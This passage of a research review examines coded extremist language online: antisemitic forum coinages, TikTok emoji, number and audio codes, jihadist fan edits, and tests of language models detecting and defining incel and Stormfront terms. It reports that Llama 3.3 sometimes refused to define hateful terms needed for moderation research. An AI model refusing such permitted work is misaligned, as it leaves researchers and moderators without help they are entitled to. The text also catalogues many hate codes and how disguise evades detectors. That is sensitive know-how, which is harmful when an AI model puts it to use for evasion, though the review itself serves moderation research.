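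A filter for explicit terms would catch little, since in the same counts only 4% of the posts with an implicit term also contained an explicit one. It's unclear how many of the rest were antisemitic, because the most common implicit term was "deep state" and others included "pedophile" and words for banks. Becker and colleagues object that counting which words occur together cannot show whether a writer who mentions a cabal means Jews or elites in general. This objection weakens the 8.6% figure more than it weakens the idea of a Rosetta stone, since Weinberg and colleagues also read 246 sentences and found that most of the implicit terms in them referred to Jews. But they had picked only sentences that contained an explicit term, which made that result more likely.

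Moderators can often find a code explained openly in the community that uses it. Weinberg and colleagues suggest starting with a few plain words such as "Jew" and "Zionist" and checking which other terms keep appearing beside them. They have not yet tested this as a way of finding new codes.

### Could a blocklist have kept up?

The study's histories of "gorillion" and "goyslop" are evidence against Benzoni's conclusion that blocklists cannot keep pace. Benzoni argues that by the time anyone flags "goyslop", the next coinage is already spreading. But both words spent years on forums before they surged, so a blocklist that added them in that period would have been ready for most of their use. A keyword list can easily match both words, at least until users respell them, and ISD used one to collect the posts it studied.

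Knowing which forum words to prepare for is harder. Benzoni writes that most new 4chan vocabulary dies out but does not say how much of it there is, and uses the four terms to illustrate stages of spread, not to represent forum slang in general. Suppose a board produced 500 hostile coinages a year and five of them spread (both figures are invented). A platform that wrote a rule for each would waste 99% of the work. Counting how often people use the 500 words would take far less work, and it wouldn't matter if most of them disappeared.

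As with the company names of 2016, a list also can't separate hostile uses from innocent ones. A ban on "goyslop" would remove complaints about breakfast cereal from people who have never heard of the conspiracy theory, and even a ban on "jewmaxxing" would remove posts by Jewish users about going to synagogue more often. Deciding how to handle these terms is likely to take longer than discovering them.

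### What embeddings and language models can detect

Benzoni also argues that moderation based on embeddings fails to close the gap. Such a system gives each post an embedding, as Magu and Luo did for single words, and compares it with the embeddings of hateful examples. A post that calls a frozen pizza "goyslop" would have an embedding close to those of other posts about pizza, so the system would treat it as harmless. For a casual user, that might even be the right result. The reasoning is sensible, but it remains a prediction because Benzoni reports no test of any embedding-based system.

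Embeddings can pick up some hidden meaning, at least across many posts. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) studied three Swedish dog whistles, including the word for "re-migration", which insiders use to mean deportation. To estimate how strongly a forum used the hidden meaning in each quarter, they measured how close posts containing the dog whistle were to plainer replacements suggested by survey participants. But a moderator has to judge a single post, and these quarterly averages don't show that embeddings can do that.

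A prompt can include a term's definition, so a language model need not rely on similarity alone. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, tested small open models on comments from 23 Reddit communities with their own slang. The best model recognised the slang sense with an F1 of 0.93 when it received one term, its definition and the preceding comments. Its F1 was 0.84 when it received the community's whole glossary. The test used ordinary slang words, whose two senses usually refer to different things. The two senses of "goyslop" can refer to the same pizza and differ only in whom the writer blames for it, so they are probably harder to tell apart.

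The definition matters because models may miss codes that the prompt leaves out. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues with 445 posts, several prompted models reached an F1 above 0.88. But only one of the leading models recognised "dancing Israelis", a reference to a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the prompt did not mention. The test left out replies and posts about obscure or very recent events, so it probably underestimates how hard new codes are to detect.

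Wiedemann and Wehrend gave models the account's name as well as the text, which can help distinguish a newspaper's report about antisemitism from an antisemitic post. On 803 German posts, the best model's F1 score rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, although some other models gained more. The name would help even less with "goyslop" if the account belongs to a nutrition channel.

ISD's classifier is a language model, and its score of 0.87 is evidence that a model can judge antisemitic posts well once a keyword search has found them. Benzoni does not give separate scores for the four terms. The score for "goyslop" could be much lower, and it would be needed before concluding that the disguise works on models as well as people.

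### Watching words move between platforms

ISD wants platforms and researchers to monitor how vocabulary moves instead of relying on word lists. It suggests following the accounts that carry terms from one platform to another, and treating a sudden rise in mainstream use of an old forum word as an early warning. A monitoring team would regularly count forum words on the forums and the large platforms. When use of a word rose sharply, someone would read examples and decide whether to add a definition to a guard model's prompt, change a rule or leave the word alone.

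Researchers have already built part of such a system. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) describes a program that collects terms used in similar contexts to known antisemitic codes and suggests them to human monitors. ISD's proposal would also track where those terms are spreading. A spike on X is a rather late signal because the term is already in use there. It would be most useful to a team that had looked up the term's meaning before it spread beyond the forums.

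It is less certain that new meanings reliably appear on fringe forums first. Boholm and colleagues compared Flashback, a Swedish forum with a strong anti-immigrant streak, with Familjeliv, a forum mostly about family life, from 2010 to 2024. Changes in terms' hidden meanings on Flashback helped to forecast later changes on Familjeliv, but not the reverse. An early-warning system needs this pattern, but Boholm and colleagues call the support for it partial, and some of the data are sparse. "Globalist" appeared 31,672 times on Flashback and only 122 times on Familjeliv, so they had to estimate values for the quarters in which nobody on Familjeliv used it.

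*Triggered* (De Kock and Hovy, 2026) found mostly the opposite pattern. It compared weekly word counts on r/News, a general news community on Reddit, with those on Stormfront and an incel forum. Fourteen terms showed a significant link between r/News and Stormfront, and the usage of 11 of them changed first on r/News. These were mostly words from the news, such as "protests" and "cdc". De Kock and Hovy had to drop words that were too rare in either community, which excluded most in-group vocabulary, so their result doesn't really contradict the Swedish one. Neither study proves that one community influenced another, because two communities may react to the same event at different speeds.

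Rare words are a problem for early warning in general. A code is rare on mainstream platforms until it spreads, so there is little data for a statistical forecast when one would be most useful. An alarm for a sudden rise from almost nothing needs less data but gives less notice.

Monitors would also have to choose which communities to watch, and the most active may not be the best choice. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) traced an antisemitic caricature across several sites. /pol/ had the most influence on its spread, possibly because users posted so many copies there, but The_Donald, a pro-Trump community on Reddit, was the most efficient at spreading it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that slang spread further when the people using it connected otherwise separate parts of a community. They studied ordinary slang within single communities, so their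 finding only indirectly supports ISD's idea of following carrier accounts.

All of this requires steady access to data from many platforms at once, and outside researchers have been losing it. Wiedemann and Wehrend collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, which Meta shut down in August 2024. The r/News data that de Kock and Hovy used stop at the end of 2022 because platform policy changed. ISD warns that it can see nearly all matching posts on some platforms but only a small part on others. If that access changes during monitoring, the data may show a spike that never happened or miss a real one.

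A platform company such as X is in a better position because it can count "gorillion" in its own posts and compare the result with public forum archives, without asking any competitor for data. Following the people who bring the words from one site to another would be much harder, even for X, because 4chan users generally post without accounts. Linking them to named profiles elsewhere would mean identifying people who had chosen to be anonymous.

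## Emoji, numbers and altered spellings on TikTok and other social platforms

Counting posts works for "gorillion" because it is a single, unusual word. On TikTok, a code may be a number, an emoji or a few seconds of music, and it may appear in the video, a comment or a username.

In a study published through the research network VOX-Pol in November 2025, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe looked for codes in the comments under one TikTok video. The video, which the *Daily Mail* had posted that January, showed Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration, including the gesture that many viewers took for a Nazi salute. By 26 January it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe collected comments by hand and sorted them into praise for Musk, responses in other languages, remarks that set insiders against outsiders, and coded extremist language.

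The coded comments used numbers such as 88 and 271, the latter a reference to the false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust. Users posted black, white and red squares to suggest the flags of Nazi Germany, and raised-hand emoji to applaud the gesture. They respelled Nazi slogans and quoted a Nazi-era marching song. Others openly displayed swastikas in their usernames.

The codes helped users evade moderation and mark the in-group, and also let them demean outsiders and hint at violence. Some commenters taught others how to use the codes correctly. The study gives no counts, so it shows which codes people used but not how common they were. A video of that gesture also probably attracted more codes than most videos. A few of the interpretations are uncertain. One comment put the number 23 beside a DNA emoji, and the study tentatively interprets 23 as W, the 23rd letter, standing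 for "white". The number may instead refer to the 23 pairs of human chromosomes, although the commenter could still have been making a point about race.

### Old codes and sudden ones

The ADL's *Coded Hate* lists phrases and images that look harmless on their own. An "early life check" is a call to look up whether someone has Jewish parents, named after the "Early Life" section of Wikipedia biographies. A juice box emoji can stand for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". "Never Lose Your Smile" comes from a picture of the lower half of the skull badge that SS units wore. As with the symbols in the ADL's database, whether a use is hateful depends on context.

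Some codes emerge quickly from news events. In late 2023 Grzegorz Braun, a far-right Polish politician, used a fire extinguisher to put out Hanukkah candles in the country's parliament. Extremists began using the fire extinguisher emoji against Jews almost immediately. People already knew what the symbol meant from the news, so it did not have to develop on a forum first, and a team that watched only forum vocabulary would have had little warning.

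Other codes last for years. The ADL traces "6 million cookies", a phrase that mocks the Holocaust, to at least 2017, and a glossary by two artists who collect far-right symbols includes 88 and 1488. Yet the artists say in an undated article in the online magazine Worldcrunch that "Each of these symbols could mean something else by next week." In *Coded language and memes* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, UNESCO also blames a "constantly evolving" repertoire for the difficulty of keeping up. Short-lived codes seldom reach a glossary, but these lists show that a platform could cover many codes without having to act quickly.

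In the same article Deborah Schnabel, who directs the Anne Frank Education Center in Frankfurt, complains that platforms don't act even against well-established codes that researchers have already made public. The artists found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts spreading such codes in three days. TikTok had discovered the code "Never Lose Your Smile" and showed a warning about Holocaust misinformation when a user searched for it, but a small change in the spelling avoided the warning and led to accounts with the SS skull as their profile picture.

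### Meaning spread over several channels

A TikTok post can include a video, text laid over it, a caption, hashtags, a sound and a username. *Jedag Jedug Jihadists* (El Ghifari, 2026) describes an Indonesian post whose meaning depends on several of these at once. The video shows old footage of Amrozi, one of the men executed for the 2002 Bali bombings, edited with fast cuts in a style that millions of Indonesians use for celebrity fan videos. Its creator asks viewers in the on-screen text whether they were this handsome when they were young, and tells them in the caption to copy the mullet and not the actions.

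A program that checked only the words would find a joke about looks and an apparently responsible disclaimer. The editing template is popular and harmless. An image classifier that didn't recognise Amrozi would find a man with a mullet. To recognise the post as a flattering tribute to a mass murderer, a viewer has to know who Amrozi is and read the text with the picture.

Usernames can also contain code words. The ADL shows a post from an account with "Noticing" in its name, a word antisemites use for claiming to see Jewish power everywhere. The caption complains that "they" banned something and adds "We notice". The post is set to Ye's song "Heil Hitler", which makes it fairly clear that "they" means Jews. This post is easier to detect because a system that recognised the song could flag it without understanding the username.

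*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (Geboers and Bösch, 2025) measured how long such posts stay online by following German TikTok posts that used two racist songs around the state elections of September 2024. The first song's lyrics call for killing Turkish people, but the posts contain only its wordless techno intro. On-screen text invites viewers to show their taste in music by saying what comes next, a popular trend that most people use for harmless songs. The pictures show tractors, work shoes or Simson motorbikes, an East German brand that became a far-right meme. Posts with the second song include its lyrics about killing immigrants, so their message is explicit.

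Geboers and Bösch collected the posts in August 2024 and checked the links again in early October and early December.

| Posts | Still online in October | Still online in December |
|---|---|---|
| Wordless intro with coded images (65 posts) | 85% | 75% |
| Wordless intro with hateful text (38 posts) | 66% | 53% |
| Openly racist song, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Openly racist song, only posts that also had hateful text | 65% | 59% |

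Posts with hateful text disappeared more often, whichever song they used. But posts with the openly racist song survived at least as often as posts with the wordless intro, so hidden meaning can't have protected them. Interpreting codes better would have done little to catch those posts. TikTok needed to check the audio, or to act on what its checks found.

The figures don't prove that TikTok removed the missing posts, because users can also delete their own. TikTok publishes reasons for its removals but doesn't identify the posts. These videos averaged under 2,000 plays, so few people could have reported them. Most of the data is also from before late 2024, when TikTok revised its guidelines to mention coded words, symbols and audio trends.

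Removing a sound is harder than removing a post. Any TikTok user can press a button to reuse the sound from someone else's video. Many users also upload their own copies, so other versions stay up after the platform bans one. Geboers and Bösch found that users had reused one version of a pop song, mixed with a speech praising Hitler, 1,036 times.

Even when a platform blocks a known phrase in one place, it may allow it in another. TikTok blocked searches for "Save Europe", yet an account with the phrase in its name had 19,000 followers. A separate post, tagged with a fascist number code, showed someone smashing a bottle in the street. TikTok added a warning about the dangerous stunt but did nothing about the extremist caption, sound and comments.

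Risius and David analysed more than 43,000 TikTok videos in *Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok*. The videos related to Agartha, a mythical utopia inside the Earth that far-right users present as a white paradise, often with AI-generated pictures. The number 271 appeared in hundreds of the videos, or at most about 2%, so a filter for the number would have missed nearly all of the trend. About 87% of the trend's links to other parts of TikTok ran through ordinary hashtags, such as the one for the children's game Roblox. Blocking those hashtags would mostly affect people who post about games.

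### Jokes, fans and people who don't know

The same problem occurs with jihadist material in Indonesia. For GNET's *Meme-To-Radicalisation Pipeline* (November 2026), Jonathan Suseno Sarwono searched TikTok and Instagram from March to August 2026. Sarwono began with songs common in jihadist videos and keywords that mix Indonesian slang and extremist terms, then followed the platforms' recommendations to similar accounts. Many posts combined Islamic State footage or jihadist songs with jokes about everyday economic complaints. Sarwono concludes that most creators had no real ties to Islamic State and wanted to be edgy, but that their jokes make its symbols seem normal and give sympathisers a place to recruit.

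In *Jihadi Nasheed on Indonesian TikTok*, El Ghifari examined videos that use two militant nasheeds (Islamic devotional songs). Users played the first over cartoon figures, video games and jokes about facing ghosts, while videos with the second were solemn and admiring. El Ghifari thinks repeated exposure makes militant imagery feel ordinary, but does not see a "neat radicalisation pipeline".

Sarwono read comments to separate people enjoying dark humour from people endorsing propaganda, a sensible way to judge jokes that reach both audiences. But neither author followed viewers over time, so their work can't show whether any became more extreme. The comments do show that some viewers feel more than amusement. Under one video about the Bali bombers, a viewer reported becoming a fan of the trio after reading a book about them.

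TikTok reported removing about 11.4 million videos by Indonesian users in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9% of them proactively. That percentage does not measure recall, because the total excludes the fan edits that stayed online.

People who post extremist sounds may not know what they are. ISD found a video of a mechanic posing with cars while a speech by the jihadist leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi played, and notes that such recordings often have misleading labels. GNET reported in 2023 that TikTok users had joined a "gnome hunting" meme without understanding its antisemitic message; some later deleted their videos and apologised. Geboers and Bösch cite a sample of 36 accounts that posted motorbike videos with a far-right sound. Only three were clearly fascist, and many of the others belonged to people who just liked motorbikes. A rule that flagged all 36 as fascist would have had a precision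 of about 8%.

A milder response makes more sense in such cases. TikTok could stop recommending the sound, or tell people what it is before they reuse it, without punishing the accounts. To find tributes like the one to Amrozi, El Ghifari suggests monitoring searches that combine the names of convicted terrorists with video editing terms. Moderators could also look for archive pictures of those men paired with popular sounds. Because both methods look for combinations, they would not flag videos for their editing style alone.

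### Sorting codes by how they work

*Beyond Surface Forms* classifies coded expressions by how they conceal meaning, which avoids the need to constantly update a list of codes. Its taxonomy has 11 classes: altered spellings, words that sound alike, abbreviations, formal ciphers, existing signs with a new agreed meaning, newly formed words, nicknames for known people or organisations, roundabout descriptions, metaphors and related figures of speech, emoji and other pictures, and switches between languages or scripts. In the study, 257 of the 1,737 coded expressions (15%) belonged to several classes.

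The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all in English. They deliberately included many posts with likely codes, and two annotators marked coded expressions in 45% of the posts. Three language models then judged each post, with and without the taxonomy in the prompt. The researchers repeated the test on 800 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews that other people had labelled. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for coded and uncoded posts.

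| Model | English, no taxonomy | English, with taxonomy | Chinese, no taxonomy | Chinese, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The taxonomy helped every model. The Chinese results are the better evidence for this because the researchers had no part in labelling those reviews. But a prompt needs the right categories, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the English posts with either of two older taxonomies than with none.

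The taxonomy also led to more false alarms. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded words in the English posts, the taxonomy raised its recall from 48% to 62% but lowered its precision from 79% to 71%. Precision would be lower still on an ordinary feed. The paper recommends the method for a first screening and warns against using it to remove posts automatically.

This approach could shorten the discovery delay, because a new code built in a familiar way would fit a class that the prompt already describes. The study doesn't quite show this, because the models may have already known many of the codes from their training data, and the researchers did not test codes that appeared later. Some classes also help less than others. A model can work out the rule behind a cipher, but connecting a fire extinguisher with an attack on Jews requires knowing about the incident in the Polish parliament.

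The classes also don't show whether a code is hateful. Anti-fascists use 161 and fascists answer with 1161, and in both codes the numbers stand for letters. A separate model or a human reviewer would have to judge how the writer is using the number. The study also used only text, so its method would find nothing in a motorbike video with a wordless intro.

### The cost of a disguise

The COVID-19 experiment by Fillies and colleagues suggested that the more heavily a message is disguised, the fewer readers understand it. Their definition of algospeak covers pictures and sounds as well as words.

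Fillies and colleagues call the point at which most of the audience can no longer follow most of the conversation the "Majority Understandable Modulation". They model the share of the audience that understands, U, as an S-shaped curve that falls as the amount of alteration, d, rises:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the amount of alteration at which half the audience still understands, and α controls how steeply understanding falls around that point. An audience with more shared background has a higher β.

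To estimate the curve, they had GPT-4o pick the six words in each sentence that most strongly marked it as misinformation. A researcher then altered these words one after another, starting with the most important. When the models tried to restore the words, an answer counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

In more than four-fifths of the combinations of model and technique, detection fell significantly as the degree of alteration increased. The models' ability to restore the original words fell significantly in about two-thirds. The technique generally mattered more than the model, and the models had little trouble with familiar respellings, such as a number in place of a letter.

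The models could often flag a sentence they couldn't decode. With one technique, GPT-4o-mini restored a single replaced word in only 40% of cases, but it still flagged most sentences after two replacements. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models may react to odd patterns without recovering the meaning. Alternatively, the unaltered words may have been enough to identify the misinformation. In either case, the result is less encouraging for moderators than it looks, because all 700 items were misinformation. A model that flagged anything unusual would have done very well on this test, but it would also flag many harmless TikTok posts, including jokes.

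The two declines support the idea of a trade-off, but it is much less certain where the threshold lies. The models had to restore each word, whereas a person may grasp the point of a sentence without doing so. The experiment also used invented examples, and the curves could be quite different for extremists' own codes, which people learn over months.

### Codes that recruits must learn

The trade-off suggests that any code meant to attract new followers has a weakness, because newcomers need explanations that moderators can often read too, as they could in the QAnon communities on Reddit and under the Musk video. The Blue Square Alliance found that some viewers of antisemitic videos wrote that they had gone straight to the comments, where others had left jokes and remarks such as "Well well well". These comments may help a model interpret a video when the video alone is not enough.

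Moderation may be useful even if it only pushes people to disguise their language more heavily. Fillies and colleagues argue that a closed code takes effort to develop and teach, and makes it harder for outsiders to join the conversation. A detector that blocks the versions outsiders can read could therefore reduce recruitment, even if insiders find another way to talk.

The argument is incomplete, though, because people can spread a meme without knowing what it means, as they did with "goyslop". Most of the people in the motorbike sample had probably never heard the lyrics. They still helped the far-right sound reach more viewers, but only those who later learned what it was could become recruits in any real sense. A code can therefore be popular on TikTok even when few public explanations of it exist.

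A small group may not want recruits. The ADL notes that some coded posts are meant to reinforce the beliefs of people who already understand the references. In the model by Fillies and colleagues, a writer balances clarity and concealment by choosing the amount of alteration that maximises U × (1 − D), where U is the message's clarity and D is the chance that a detector flags it. The table compares two audiences using invented figures.

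| Alteration | Detector flags | Public understands | Understood by the public and missed | Insiders understand | Understood by insiders and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80% | 90% | 18% | 98% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| Heavy | 20% | 10% | 8% | 75% | 60% |

A writer addressing the public does best with a moderately disguised message, because heavy disguise loses most of the audience, but a writer addressing insiders does best with heavy disguise. The need to be understood therefore does much more to protect the general public than to expose closed groups, which can also teach their codes in private chats that moderators never see.

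But a group that stays on TikTok usually leaves some evidence in public. When Geboers and Bösch searched for the music-taste trend from a new account, the ninth result was a post with the racist song's intro. Commenters on similar posts had quoted some of the missing lyrics, so a moderator could have read there part of what follows the intro.

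## Language models tested on incel and Stormfront vocabulary

A language model, like a human moderator, can use nearby comments and posts to work out what a code means. The best evidence for this is the study of Incels and Stormfront by de Kock and colleagues, who posted a first version in June 2025 and published the final one in March 2026. They measured how well models could recognise and define words from each forum's coded vocabulary when given different amounts of help.

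### From 19 million posts to two word lists

The researchers collected all 19.4 million public posts on the two forums up to November 2024, about half from each. A typical Incels member had written 25 very short posts, while a typical Stormfront member had written three, each about four times as long.

To find candidate words, a program placed users and words in a shared space, with words close to the people who used them. It grouped the users into clusters and ranked words by how near they were to the clusters' centres. For each forum, De Kock and colleagues took the top 3,050 words, and one doctoral researcher in sociology who specialised in these groups labelled them all, using ten posts per word as a guide. This gave 1,401 in-group terms for Incels and 399 for Stormfront, with the remaining words used as negative examples.

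De Kock and colleagues wanted their lists to contain stable terms, so they used yearly snapshots of the forums and kept only words with more than 20 users. They also excluded non-alphabetic characters, so neither 88 nor the triple parentheses could appear. Ordinary words with a hidden meaning could still be included.

Of the 1,401 incel terms, 570 contain one of seven building blocks: "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid". Members combine these freely. For example, a "tallcel" is a tall incel. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026), a study of an incel wiki, describes the vocabulary as a "combinatorial toolkit". One of the forms, "-maxxing", has since become ordinary slang.

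### Recognising in-group words

The study tested seven Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mixtral models from about 2024 on three tasks for which they had no special training. In the classification task, a model had to label a word as in-group language or not. In the retrieval task, it had to list all the in-group words in a post. In the third task, it had to define a word.

The prompts had four levels of context. The first gave the word and a general description of in-group language. The second added detailed instructions, including the forum's name and ideology. The third also included one post containing the word, and the fourth included ten. The retrieval task used only the first two levels because the model already had a post to read.

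Llama 3.3, one of the two largest models, did best at classification on both forums. The last row of the table gives the F1 score, calculated from the word counts, that a program would get by answering "yes" to every word.

| | Incels | Incels, without the seven building blocks | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group terms among the words tested | 1,401 of 3,050 | 831 of 2,480 | 399 of 3,050 |
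| Best F1 | 0.800 | 0.710 | 0.644 |
| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The Stormfront result is better than it looks, because in-group terms were much rarer on that list. Removing the 570 terms from the Incels list also changed its mix of words, which explains part of the drop in F1 from 0.800 to 0.710. If the model's precision and recall on the full list were both 80%, and it were equally good at the remaining words, F1 would still fall to about 0.75. The rest of the drop suggests that the building blocks made words easier to recognise.

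A model that recognises "-cel" can flag new words ending in it, which helps it keep pace with changing vocabulary. But recognising a word's parts did not help the models much in defining the word. They sometimes interpreted "-cel" as meaning that someone excelled at something.

Detailed instructions raised the best F1 by about 0.10 on each forum. Adding example posts did not consistently raise it further, because most models then found more in-group terms but also flagged more ordinary words. De Kock and colleagues suggest that posts from an extremist forum make any word in them look connected to the group. If so, moderators who give a model example posts will probably get more false alarms when they ask it whether a word is code.

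Retrieval scores were similar, although the researchers had expected retrieval to be harder. However, they scored only one target word per post, so a model lost no points for wrongly flagging other words in the same post. The score is therefore a poor measure of how many false alarms a moderator would see.

### What ten posts add to a definition

Example posts helped much more when the model had to define a word. Llama 3.3 defined 300 in-group terms from each forum at each level of context, for a total of 2,400 definitions. Experts graded each definition as correct, partially correct or incorrect without knowing which prompt had produced it. For Incels, the share of correct definitions rose from 44.7% with the least context to 90.3% with ten posts.

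Giving the model a single example post did little to improve its definitions of incel terms. One post may show an unusual use, and the model sometimes based its whole definition on that use. Providing several posts usually corrects this, but it did not for "apache", which refers to a transphobic meme, because all ten posts happened to be about real helicopters.

For Stormfront terms, providing one example post improved the definitions a lot, but providing ten helped little more, and the share of correct definitions reached only 73.5%. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. One post in their data contains "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama 3.3 expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". The surrounding text can show that the letters are a friendly sign-off between Klan supporters, but many phrases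 would fit, and neither this post nor more like it would show which one is right. A symbol poses the same problem if its meaning depends on a convention that nobody explains in the posts.

To interpret these codes, a model needs a source that explains them, such as the ADL's database, which has an entry for KLASP. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026), human readers similarly often could not interpret difficult cybercrime chats from the immediate conversation, and did much better with outside knowledge and more of the discussion.

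A moderator may not always need an acronym's exact expansion, though. If a model described KLASP as a Klan greeting without giving the words it stands for, the moderator would still know enough to decide what to do with the post.

In a few cases, Llama 3.3 refused to define a term because the term was hateful, mainly when given the most basic prompt, which did not explain that the request was for research. Refusal training can therefore interfere with moderation unless the prompt states the purpose.

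### Further training on forum posts

De Kock and colleagues also tried training a model further instead of changing its prompt. They used XLM-T, an encoder, which turns text into numbers for classification and does not write replies. They first trained it on about 9 million posts from each forum by hiding some words and having it predict them, which requires no human labels. They then trained it on a labelled collection of mostly jihadist and alt-right material to judge how radical a post was and how urgently it needed intervention.

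The table shows the macro-F1 scores in English.

| Text used for further training | Need for intervention | Degree of radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.646 | 0.564 |
| Incels | 0.681 | 0.596 |
| Stormfront | 0.638 | 0.596 |
| Both forums | 0.667 | 0.600 |

The largest gain in the study, 0.052, came from an encoder that was trained on Incels posts and learned to predict a post's ideology and how radical it was at the same time.

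Surprisingly, incel posts helped with jihadist and alt-right material, and they helped more than Stormfront posts did on the first task. The encoder can't have learned many jihadist codes from Incels. It may have learned how hostile forum users write, or just how people write short, informal posts. Training another copy on posts from a football forum would have helped separate these explanations, but the study includes no such comparison.

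In a smaller test of hate speech detection, matching the forum's ideology to the type of hatred did help slightly. Training on Stormfront posts raised the score for detecting hatred of immigrants from 0.770 to 0.781 but did not improve the misogyny score, while training on Incels posts raised the misogyny score from 0.788 to 0.799. In French, further training on the mostly English forums lowered the basic score for judging radicalisation by 0.017 to 0.039.

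### Missing examples or missing ability

The definitions are the best evidence of what held the models back. Llama 3.3 defined fewer than half of the terms correctly at first, but nine in ten once it was given posts containing them. Its reasoning ability had not changed, so for most incel terms it must have lacked information about how the forum used them. This is encouraging because a company can add posts to a prompt without retraining the model, but someone still has to notice the word first.

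The inference needs some qualification. The barest prompt did not mention Incels, so the rise to 90.3% includes any gain from learning where the word came from. Model ability also mattered, as larger models generally classified words better than smaller ones given the same prompt. Only one person labelled each list, so some of the models' "errors" may be disagreements with that person. In a trial on 300 words per forum, agreement between annotators was fairly high, at 0.81 for Incels and 0.72 for Stormfront, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Mislabelled words could shift the F1 scores by a few points, but they could hardly explain why correct definitions doubled.

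It is less clear whether the missing examples were recent. De Kock and colleagues did not compare old terms with new ones, and their selection favoured words that had stayed in use. Llama 3.3 may have been trained on few posts from such forums, and so have failed on words that had been in use for years.

### Newer models and newer words

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested the effect of time directly, but used everyday Korean words, not extremist ones. They dated 4,271 new words and compared how well 21 models defined those that appeared before and after each model's training data ended. The table shows the share of correct definitions when models were given only the word and when they were also given one sentence using it.

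| Model (end of training data) | Earlier words, alone | Earlier words, with a sentence | Later words, alone | Later words, with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 22.1% | 45.2% | 7.1% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9% | 71.9% | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | 40.8% | 62.2% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (February 2026) | 57.5% | 70.0% | 19.5% | 41.5% |

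All four models did much worse on the later words, and a single sentence helped all of them. So the lack of recent examples still limits models, including those from 2026. The figures for the last two models are based on few words, because only 237 entries date from 2025 or 2026.

Language models often don't know new words, even ones that came into use before their training data ends. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13 to 30% of the words from the last year its training data covered, probably because few documents had used those words by then. Web search helped but did not fully solve the problem.

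Even with one sentence of context, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 failed to define more than half of the later words correctly. Ten posts might have improved the results, as they did for the incel terms. Without a sentence, the models found blends and abbreviations especially difficult, which is consistent with the trouble with Stormfront's acronyms. The benchmark leaves out old words with new meanings, so it can't show how well these models handle dog whistles.

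The closest test of a recent model on hostile vocabulary is in Chinese. *New Terms, New Toxicity* used 490 sentences in which new words or new senses conveyed something harmful, including insults and references to crime. GPT-4o detected 55.8% of them and Gemini 3 Flash 91.8%. A small Qwen model initially detected 62.1%, then 92.9% after the researchers trained it to look up unfamiliar terms on the web. With similar training but no search, it detected 87.6% but often gave the wrong reason. For example, it correctly flagged a pun on the word for "mentally ill" but explained it as a remark about someone being emotionally distant.

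These results probably overstate how much search would help with a closed group's codes. The researchers included a term only if the first page of Google results showed its harmful meaning. This was a sensible way to avoid treating innocent words as toxic, but it meant every term tested already had a public explanation. A code known only on one forum would have no public explanation, so the model would need posts from the forum itself.

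Looking up definitions automatically can also make detection worse. In *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues gave a small 2024 Llama model definitions from Wiktionary's slang lists, which include incel terms. Recall rose from 89.1% to 91.6% on Italian comments but fell from 96.6% to 80.6% on English posts. The English posts were more openly hostile, so the model already caught nearly all of them without help. The two annotators, who also co-wrote the study, still generally preferred explanations that drew on retrieved material, which also included Wikipedia and feminist books. Definitions may therefore be more useful for helping a reviewer understand a flagged post than for helping the model flag it.

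### The training-data dilemma

Developers commonly remove toxic text from training data to make language models less likely to produce it. De Kock and colleagues point out that this may also weaken the models' ability to recognise extremist language. They did not train models with and without such text, so their results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

Other studies have tested how toxic language in general, as training data, affects models. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that removing toxic text from training data made models worse at classifying toxicity. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added 4chan posts to a clean web collection. Models that had seen more 4chan text produced more toxic output at first. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those that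 had seen more of it became less toxic than the others, up to a point. The added posts seem to have given the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats from training data kept models from acquiring that knowledge, even when someone later tried to teach it to them. Filtering did not give lasting protection against toxic behaviour, possibly because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. If that explanation is right, filtering out extremist forums is a poor trade-off, because the model would lose precise knowledge such as the meaning of KLASP but could still write hateful things in plain English.

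Filters also leave a good deal of extremist text in training data. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text. They estimate that at least one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech, which implies hundreds of thousands in the full collection even if they have overcounted tenfold. The estimate relies on a close reading of only 30 documents, about half of which contained such material. Most of the extremist sites they identified had only one document in the sample. Training on Dolma would therefore expose a model to some extremist writing, but perhaps to too few uses of any one code for the model to learn it.

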